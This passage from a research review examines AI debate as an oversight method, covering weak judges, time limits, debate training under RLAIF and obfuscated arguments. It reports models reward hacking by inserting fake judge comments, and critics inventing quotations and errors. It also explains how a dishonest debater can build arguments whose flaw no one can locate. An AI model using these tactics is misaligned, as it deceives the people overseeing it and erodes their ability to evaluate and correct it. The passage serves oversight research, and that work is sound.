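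Extra time also helped very little. With unlimited time, people corrected about one in seven wrong first answers to the proportion problems and one in nine to the syllogisms. When someone's final answer was right, their first answer had also been right 75% of the time for proportions and 88% for syllogisms. People who gave the same wrong answer twice were highly confident both times. They also tended to repeat the same pattern from one problem to the next, so the mistakes seem to depend more on the person than on the time limit.

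### Does a deadline imitate a lack of ability?

A good reasoner in a hurry may in some respects look much like a weak reasoner with no time limit. Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011), in *When logic and belief collide*, divided people into three groups by how often they endorsed the logically correct conclusions. The group with the poorest logic and the strongest belief bias answered rapidly. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, also report that both time and cognitive ability alter the effect of believability.

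But the resemblance may be superficial. If someone answers quickly because they don't bother to think, a judge on a deadline resembles them fairly well, and giving that person time and a reason to use it might help. Someone who lacks the ability will still be wrong with more time. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that people took longer on syllogisms where logic and belief conflicted but were still less accurate on them, so slower answers are not necessarily better. Bago and De Neys can't tell which kind of person answered wrongly in their experiments, because few people chose to rethink.

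The 2005 and 2017 results are also hard to reconcile completely. Thompson and colleagues (2018) side with the later one, citing further experiments in which people gave logically sound answers under a very challenging deadline. The results may conflict because the problems differed in difficulty. Trippas and colleagues found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones, and Bago and De Neys deliberately used short, simple problems to keep reading time low. Their participants may also have been reluctant to change their first answer after committing to it. A debate transcript is more like a complex problem than a simple one, so a deadline might reduce accuracy more there than it did in 2017.

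The psychologists' findings are hard to apply to the debate experiments for two reasons. First, belief bias depends on prior beliefs, and readers have none about what an invented spaceship wants. Second, a hurried reader of fiction mostly goes wrong by missing a paragraph, which isn't the mistake the psychologists studied. Intuition can still mislead, but it also misled judges who had no time limit. Michael and colleagues blamed a false intuition for 29% of the wrong verdicts in their debates.

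The bigger obstacle is the length of the text. Bago and De Neys set their deadline equal to reading time, so that no time would be left for reasoning. They criticized earlier experiments with longer problems, which had needed a 12-second deadline, because that left ample time for deliberation. By their rule, the limit for a QuALITY story would be between 15 and 30 minutes. Parrish and colleagues' limits of 90 seconds and five minutes were so much shorter that they mainly took away the judge's chance to read the story.

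To take away reasoning time, an experimenter would have to let judges read the story at their own pace and then limit their time on the arguments. Neither of the 2022 studies did this. Such an experiment would still test only capable people who are short of time. Its results would be relevant to the real problem of overworked supervisors who check hundreds of outputs a day, but much less relevant to supervisors who couldn't follow the argument however much time they had.

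### Which gap should experiments imitate?

Researchers have taken different positions on this, but they conflict less than they seem to. Michael and colleagues hold that hiding the story is closer than a time limit to judging systems that know far more than the judge does. The comparison above supports them, but their claim covers only knowledge, not reasoning.

Radhakrishnan thinks that having a weaker model judge a stronger one is probably more relevant to the position people will eventually be in. He still began with hidden information, because such experiments were more likely to work with the models of 2023 and plausibly contain "similar dynamics". The first reason is much weaker now that models can argue fluently over several rounds. The second matters more, and it is open to doubt. In a hidden-passage debate, the opponent often helps by quoting a line that the judge hasn't seen. A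 judge who already has the whole passage needs different help, such as someone to point out where an inference fails.

Kenton and colleagues, who want the gap to come from several abilities at once, go further and call the hidden-passage judge artificially limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly calls for experiments that accurately simulate the future gap between people and superhuman systems, using both human and model judges, and for trials on tasks where AI systems might surpass people. Kenton and his coauthors also work at Google DeepMind, so these aren't two independent opinions. Nobody knows what the future gap will look like, so we can't check whether an experiment simulates it accurately.

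Papers disagree about which gap the time-limited studies created. Carro and colleagues describe them as short debates without full access to information. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites them, alongside the hidden-passage studies, for the claim that debate helps when the judge knows less than the debaters and gives little benefit once that difference is removed. The time-limited studies are presumably cited for the second half of that claim. But judges who have skimmed a story for 90 seconds still don't know most of what is in it, so a failure of debate under those conditions is weak evidence about judges who have all the facts.

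Carro and colleagues used a debater that scores higher than its model judges on standard benchmarks. They argue that this captures a broader difference in capability, including persuasion, than hidden text or access to tools would, but acknowledge that the measure is limited. The gap was largest for people and small open models and smallest for the leading commercial models. The human judges were not experts, so they lacked facts as well as whatever else separates them from Claude Opus 4.5. When such a judge picks the wrong answer, the debater's higher benchmark score doesn't show whether the judge was missing a fact or couldn't follow the argument.

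## Does debate help a weaker model that sees the whole problem?

In the shared-information design, the judge model reads the same problem as the debaters, and the baseline is the judge working alone. In 2024 experiments, debate barely improved on that baseline. Two 2026 projects with much stronger models found clearer gains, though in one of them debate made no difference for two of the five pairs of models.

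### Early trials with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues first tried debates about questions that the judge could read in full. After a few weeks without success, they turned to QuALITY and hid its passages from the judge. In their advice to other researchers, they distinguish three set-ups, each with its own baseline.

| Set-up | Example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters are a stronger model than the judge | GPT-4-Turbo debates, GPT-3.5-Turbo judges | The judge alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |
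| Debaters have information the judge lacks | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, but the judge can't see the story | Consultancy |
| Debaters and judge are equal | GPT-4-Turbo in every role, with the same information | GPT-4-Turbo alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |

The top and bottom rows are harder tests, because a judge who answers alone has no unreliable consultant to drag it down.

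One of the researchers later explained the early failures in an online discussion of the paper. Models weaker than GPT-4 judged too poorly to benefit from debate. When GPT-4 played every role, it had no expert to learn from. The transcript mostly added noise on questions it already answered well, and the debaters didn't know enough to make a sound case on questions it answered badly. The team had done no training and didn't regard a few weeks of failure as strong evidence against debate.

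The discussion had started with a critic who thought the paper's abstract overstated its result. The abstract said that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, without adding that this result came from one dataset on which the debaters knew more than otherwise similar judges. The critic wanted a test on something like physics questions, with a notably weaker model as the judge and its unaided answers as the baseline. The researcher promised to add caveats and said they would think less of debate if, once GPT-5 existed, its debates didn't raise a GPT-4 judge above the judge's unaided score on tasks where GPT-5 alone does far better than GPT-4.

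### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran something close to the critic's experiment in 2024, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and used four judges, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Three tasks came with an article that only the debaters could read: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In five others the judge saw everything: ordinary GPQA, exam questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA questions that invite common falsehoods, artificial logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Each math problem had two short Python programs as answers, only one of which computed the right result. The ninth task, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images. Only Gemini Pro 1.5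 judged it, because the other judges could not see images.

Debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per turn. For each turn, the debater wrote four versions of its argument and picked the one it considered most persuasive. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone. In the middle column, the judge answering alone did not have the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge (three tasks) | Whole problem shown, text only (five tasks) |
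|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On the image questions debate and answering alone didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger party to learn from, as in Khan's failed trials. The evidence that debate helps a judge that sees the whole problem therefore comes from only one of the four judges, and correcting for testing four judges would raise its p-value above the usual threshold. A small benefit is still possible, because with 640 questions in that group, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of more than three points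 either way.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. The result is least certain for the image questions, where Kenton and colleagues call the difference significant in their main text but list it as an exception in an appendix. This study was the first to show that debate beats consultancy on questions the judge can read in full. But consultancy is the weaker baseline, and a judge answering alone would usually have done about as well as one using debate.

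When there was an article, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best by simply reading it. Debate is only worth using if the judge can't have the text or can't make use of it.

The judges may have been better at answering questions than at weighing arguments. Developers tune models on direct questions and use benchmarks of direct questions to choose between training methods, so debate transcripts are unfamiliar input. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a little training in judging would let judges do better with a debate than on their own. In the hidden-passage experiments described earlier, Radhakrishnan improved a judge by training it, but nobody had tried this with a judge that could see the whole problem.

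Debater strength mattered less than it had for Khan and colleagues. Kenton's team rated five debaters of varying strength by how often they persuaded Gemini Pro 1.5. On the tasks with hidden articles, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On the tasks without them, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less, perhaps because a judge that can see the problem depends less on the debaters' arguments.

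### The same science questions with and without an explanation

GPQA offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Kenton and colleagues used it with and without hidden information. The expert who wrote each question also wrote a detailed explanation of the right answer. In one version, the debaters could read and quote the explanation while the judge saw only the question and two answers. In the other, nobody had the explanation.

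Debate clearly helped in the group of tasks that contains the first version and barely helped in the group that contains the second. But Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on whole groups, not on the GPQA pair separately. A clear result would be hard to get from that pair anyway, because with 128 questions, an accuracy near 75% could be off by about seven and a half points in either direction.

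The two conditions also differ in more than what the judge can see, because the explanation gives the debaters expert knowledge. Without it, both debaters may be unsure of the answer to a graduate-level chemistry question, and the one assigned the right answer may be unable to say why it is right. With it, the dishonest debater has to find support for a wrong answer in a text written to establish the right one, which is much harder than picking misleading lines from a story. A bigger gain with the explanation could therefore come from better-informed debaters, the dishonest debater's harder task or the judge's lack of information, and these effects can't be separated in this design.

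An experiment would need a third version to separate these causes, in which the judge reads the explanation and also sees the debate. Kenton and colleagues let judges read the explanation, but had them answer without a debate.

### When the model picks its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer, with open debate, in which one of the two debaters argues for its own answer. For this they used only the existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with hidden articles, 84% of text questions shown in full and 71% of image questions.

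In these open consultancies, judges were about equally likely to be convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were slightly less accurate when the model had picked the right answer and much more accurate when it had picked the wrong one.

Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate is at a disadvantage because the model is usually right. If the model is right on 84% of questions, a judge who always agrees with it scores 84%. If an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy on those questions by one point, it must raise accuracy on the other 16% by more than five points to make up the loss.

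Kenton and colleagues still prefer debate, because they care most about what a judge would teach a model in training. A judge who approves the model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers will reinforce the mistakes. The protocol with the highest overall accuracy may therefore not be the most useful for training, and the argument for debate when the judge sees the whole problem is mainly about training.

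### Judges who were told the flaw and missed it

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, reached the wrong verdict despite seeing the whole problem. Half were about PrOntoQA puzzles, in which a judge gets a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and must decide which of two chains of reasoning is valid. The researchers had made the false chain by negating statements in the true one. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these 12 debates, often even though the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

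This is a clear example of a reasoning gap, because the judge had all the premises and had been told where to look. In the hidden-passage debates, the most common problem was instead that the honest debater hadn't produced the right evidence.

The 12 TruthfulQA debates were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by reading it in a way that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly. In another two, the judge was inattentive and let the dishonest debater steer it toward one part of the question. One debate involved a logical error, and in the last, nobody could have settled the question without outside facts.

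Kenton and colleagues tried having judges think step by step before answering, but accuracy either didn't change significantly or got worse. They guess that weak judges put their own poor reasoning ahead of the better reasoning in the transcript.

### Code and logic puzzles in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, changes the participants' roles so that neither copy of the stronger model has to defend an answer it would have rejected. One copy, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. The other, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree. The weaker model then marks the solution right or wrong.

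The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic. Another condition gives the judge only the problem and the solution, which is closest to asking the judge directly.

The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, with programs checked for correctness by hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and has to produce the exact output for a new grid.

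The researchers score judges by macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can look accurate when most solutions are right. For each class of solution, right and wrong, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the solutions the judge correctly put in the class, FP those it put there wrongly and FN those it missed. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

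The next table gives gains in macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. "Own checking" is the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked something out for itself instead of summarizing what it had read. The table gives this share for consultancy first, then for debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater and judge solving alone | Debate minus consultancy | Critic's first message minus solution alone | Own checking |
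|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% → 53% |

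The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The puzzle results are less precise because there were only 120 puzzles. The real gain for the Gemini pair could be anywhere from 6 to 23 points. The results in the bottom two rows rule out gains larger than about three to five points.

The Gemini and Claude rows come close to the test that Khan's co-author proposed. The debaters solved far more puzzles than the judges could, the judges saw everything, and a critic's message raised the judges' scores well above their scores with the solution alone. The match isn't exact because the judge here marks somebody else's solution, which is easier than finding one.

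On average across these three pairs, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. They did so 7 to 10 points less often than with consultancy, while the rate at which they rejected correct solutions hardly changed. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because on its own it rejected too many correct solutions, and the critic's agreement often led it to accept them.

### What makes a critic useful

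The researchers propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

All five debaters were better at marking solutions than at writing them, but two of the pairs still gained nothing from debate. That advantage alone is therefore not enough to make a critic useful. In those two pairs, the critic marked solutions about as well as the judge did alone, so it could add little. The judges also checked less after receiving a critique.

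*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their own study, gives an example of each outcome. One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from a star, a tree with every other node attached to one center. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than *n*. A judge without a critic traced the sample inputs and one easy case, drew up a table of checks and approved the program. The critic pointed out the bound for stars and gave a failing input with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because a three-node star already totals 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A judge who saw the critic's argument worked through the bound and the example, and rejected the program.

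In the other example, the program was right for every *n* from 1 upward and wrong for *n* = 0, as the critic said. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case and would have printed 4. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence, although a quick look at the code would have confirmed it.

Both critics reduced the question of whether a program is correct to one small claim that takes a minute to check. To benefit, the judge only had to trace one input correctly, even if it couldn't solve the problem itself.

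The theory fits all five pairs, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and five cases are a weak test. Every pair met both conditions or neither, so no pair combined a better critic with a lazy judge or a poor critic with a diligent one. The pairs that gained were also the more capable ones, and general ability may explain why they met both conditions.

The critics also had no incentive to mislead the judges, since each was free to agree or disagree and none had been trained to win. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. The judges were in effect adopting the opinions of well-informed and mostly honest critics. This result is useful, but it doesn't show how the judges would perform with a critic that invents flaws.

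### How much of the gain came from the judge's weakness?

The researchers reused the recorded debates of the larger Qwen pair with a stronger judge and a simpler judging prompt. The original prompt instructed the judge to treat the proposer's defense as biased, to trace an example itself and to name a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution, and the simpler prompt left out all three instructions.

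| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scores stayed between 83 and 85, while consultancy scores rose by almost 13 points. About half of the 14-point headline gain for this pair therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse on its own, and the researchers treat 7.3 points as the better estimate. They didn't rerun the two puzzle pairs with the simpler prompt, so those gains may shrink as well. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because the model started producing verdicts that the software couldn't read.

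The instruction to work through an example caused some of the judge's errors. In a sample of debates where both sides had correctly agreed about a solution, the judge sometimes made up a counterexample, got the arithmetic wrong partway through and overruled them. Reasoning step by step had not helped Kenton's judges either.

Three further tests bear on how debate produced its gain:

- Removing the rebuttals changed nothing. In the three pairs that gained, verdicts after the critic's first message agreed with verdicts after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. One independent critique would have done the job at lower cost.
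- Adding a second consultant didn't replace the critic. It left the larger Qwen judge no better off and made the smallest one significantly worse. In Arnesen's experiment, hearing a consultant for each answer had closed most of the gap to debate, but those consultants had to disagree. Here each defended a solution of its own, and neither looked for mistakes in the other's.
- Flawed test questions can turn debate into a liability. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges who read debates approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution.

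The researchers attribute the last result to flaws in the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and the last. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten days, but the tests accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote a program that returned ten, which the judge approved and the tests rejected. The researchers found a quality problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but they were explaining a result they didn't want, and they haven't reported debate scores on the repaired benchmark.

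They also stopped using math problems that are marked only by the final answer. In pilot debates, models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense. A critic who points out a bad step then misleads the judge, because the answer is still right. One critic instead approved a wrong answer of 300 to a problem about sharing candy, after checking the arithmetic but not the solver's reading of the question.

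### Training a model against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind nevertheless used such math problems for the most ambitious test so far. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model for a long time with feedback from a weaker judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model, rather than a person, rates answers. The model being trained tends to find answers that the judge mistakenly rates highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

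A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was trained on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In debate, the same model also plays a critic who sees the solution and argues against it. The judge votes eight times, and each side's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress and to train one comparison model, which was rewarded for correct answers.

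They track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here a positive is a solution that the judge approves. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose again that 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves 65 of those and 15 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.49. If the model then learns to please the judge, and the judge approves 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96 while the MCC falls to 0.20.

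In the baseline, reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the model's accuracy declined. The model learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or a nonexistent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

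With a critic in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the model's accuracy didn't collapse.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge's signal and the known answers. The two-point gain is small, and the stated 99.9% probability that debate is better is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues give more weight to the stability, because someone training a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop there.

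But accuracy with debate leveled off after about 40% of training, as did the results of matches between earlier and later versions of the solver and the critic. The researchers don't know why accuracy stayed below the level reached with known answers.

In one of their side experiments, they trained a critic on known answers in two ways. It learned to mark solutions reasonably well when rewarded for its own accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic could tell right from wrong but struggled to convince a noisy or stubborn judge. This resembles the failure with *n* = 0 in the code experiments, and it suggests that the judge's limits may restrict performance more than the critic's do.

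The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, its criticisms grew longer, the judge favored them for their length, and the critic won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors think that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players, and they concede that a critic with 150 words can't always explain a subtle mistake. Prompting the critic to be an honest broker made no difference by the end of training. The critic conceded often at first but almost never later, and it began to quibble over the wording of problems.

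Wells and others report a less favorable result from a similar set-up in a concurrent 2026 project. Their solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Their model had scored close to the maximum on an easier set of problems, and they had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave it room to improve.

### Limiting how much the judge can reason

Wells and others capped the debaters' reasoning. Capping the judge's reasoning would be a model's closest equivalent to a time limit, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried an extreme version. They switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its written reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself.

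Unlike the hurried readers in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, the weakened judge still read everything.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool this judge even faster than the ordinary one. Adding a critic slowed this, and adding a rebuttal by the solver slowed it further. The model's accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest with both a critic and a rebuttal. With both, it came close to the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge and a critic alone. The rebuttal had made no difference with the ordinary judge.

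This is the best evidence so far that replying to the critic can help. Rebuttals added almost nothing in Khan's experiments, Arnesen's experiments, or the code and logic study, but the judges there either lacked the text or could reason normally. A judge seems to need a reply to a criticism when it can't work out for itself whether the criticism is fair.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. With the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. The solver responded in a similar style, and its rebuttals also seem to have turned the judge's attention back to the mathematics, but this was not the kind of argument the researchers had hoped to see.

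In another test, solvers told to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. As long as a critic was present, they reached about the same accuracy as usual with either judge. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge, however, kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it, though the solver still learned to solve problems about as well as usual.

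The experiment tests only two settings, a judge that reasons normally and one that hardly reasons. It also changes the judge's reasoning and reply length together, so either might explain the results. It measures the judge while two players are learning to exploit it, which is harsher than anything Parrish's judges faced. A closer analogue of a human time limit would give the same judge a fixed set of recorded debates with different reasoning allowances, such as zero, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, and also measure its unaided accuracy at each allowance. None of the projects described here has done this.

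## Does debate help people who have the facts but cannot follow a long argument?

No published experiment appears to have measured this directly. The closest evidence comes from debates about physics puzzles that OpenAI ran in 2019 and 2020. The judges could read the whole problem, but dishonest debaters found a kind of argument that neither the judge nor the honest debater could fault. Later theoretical work offers a partial solution, and two experiments with people are relevant to parts of the question.

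### Physics puzzles

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, early 2020) describes the team's first half-year of debates. The team wanted a procedure that rewards an expert for giving a layperson the right answer, because paying a physicist by how good the answers look to a layperson would reward lazy and wrong ones. People played both debaters, and the team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

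The team tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, though the judge could see limited quotes. They moved on to puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* partly because these require concepts that the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing, and they thought any useful method would have to handle such concepts. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team looked for puzzles that debaters could reliably answer, that smart and attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single simple argument would settle.

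These judges had a reasoning gap, though not a pure one, since some of them also lacked the physics.

Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions, answered with questions of their own and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

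### Narrowing a debate to one small claim

The team responded with stricter rules that force a debate toward a single point:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument, also in 250 characters.
3. The debater under attack concedes an objection or challenges it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
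4. When the rounds run out, or nobody challenges an objection, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed, the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and then that two of those are between 5 and 10. A judge who couldn't have settled the original question can easily see that 7 is the only prime in that range.

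The dishonest debater can still exploit ambiguity. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the claim of two primes is true, but the debater has presumably counted 5 twice. The team therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which point the debate has since turned to, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. An AI system can be copied this way. For people, the team proposed using a teammate who has read only the earlier part, or going back and replaying the debate.

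In the physics debates, one dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air, and each half of the argument relied on a different meaning. Under cross-examination, the debater has to commit to one meaning.

### Arguments that nobody can fault

These rules assume that the honest debater knows which claim to attack. This assumption failed when Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. She was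 fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

The judge could in principle compare the two arguments and prefer the one about perpetual motion. But debate is supposed to spare the judge from weighing two large arguments, because the ability to do so is unlikely to extend to subjects the judge doesn't understand.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that this was a general problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Their simplest illustration is about RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. An honest debater shows that it has prime factors by applying a reliable test that doesn't reveal what the factors are. The dishonest debater denies it with two claims:

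- There is no prime factor smaller than some number *X*.
- There is no prime factor larger than *X*.

At least one of these claims must be false. But if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number, which is far beyond known methods. The honest debater can only reply that there is an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

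A debater can construct such arguments systematically. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater chooses a related statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. Each claim can be split again in the same way, which doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who picks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

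Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and nobody should expect to find the error. The physics arguments worry them more, because the honest arguments are also long and can fail at any of many points. They mapped out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written down. To side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. Barnes and Christiano think requiring that much confidence is probably unreasonable.

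The evidence consists of worked examples, with no figures for how often judges were fooled. The researchers also hadn't systematically asked other physics experts to look for the flaws. A better physicist might find some of them, but could presumably also hide flaws better.

### Forty steps at 98%

If a judge assesses each step of a 40-step argument correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of assessing all 40 steps correctly is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. At 99% per step, the chance is 67%. Reaching 90% for the whole argument would take 99.7% per step.

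Suppose half of such arguments are sound, the other half have one faulty step, and the judge rejects an argument if any step they check looks wrong.

| What the judge does | Sound arguments accepted | Faulty arguments rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 40 steps | 45% | 99% | 72% |
| Checks one step, and the honest debater knows where any flaw is | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Checks one step chosen at random, because nobody knows where the flaw is | 98% | 4% | 51% |

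The middle row shows debate working as intended. The debaters do the searching, and the judge makes one decision of the kind they are good at. An obfuscated argument moves the judge to the bottom row, where the verdict is little better than chance. Adding time or patience moves the judge toward the top row, where they reject more than half of all sound arguments.

Real errors are not independent. A judge who misunderstands displacement will misjudge every step that uses it, while one who understands it may get them all right, so the chance of judging every step correctly is higher than 45%. But rechecking the argument won't correct a misunderstanding, though it would catch most random slips.

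*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a mathematical model of a person questioning a single AI system. The person accepts a claim only after enough checks have passed. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is a product with one factor per check, which generalizes the 0.98⁴⁰ calculation. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

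Replacing one long check with several small ones can help if the small ones are easy enough to make up for their number. In a simulated example about multiplying tables of numbers, with assumed levels of difficulty, five small random checks met the required error rates, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort did not. The simulations involved no people, so they don't show how much easier a real judge would find a small check.

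There is some older evidence, and it isn't encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Together the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge who sees one step doesn't have to follow the whole argument, but may need the rest of it to understand that step.

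### Why a quote can settle a story

Disputes about a story are often about whether something happened in it. If one debater says that a character never left the ship and the other produces a software-verified quote in which she walks across the Moon, the judge can settle the dispute without knowing anything else about the story.

In a dispute about a long argument, the judge can already see every sentence, so quoting step 23 of 40 only proves that the step is there. The judge has to decide whether it follows from the steps before it, and no software confirms that. Even if a debater shows that step 23 is correct, an error in any of the other 39 could undermine the conclusion.

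The debaters' position also differs. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, an honest debater who suspected a claim was false could search the whole story for the line that refuted it. Debaters sometimes missed that line, but they could have found it with a few more minutes.

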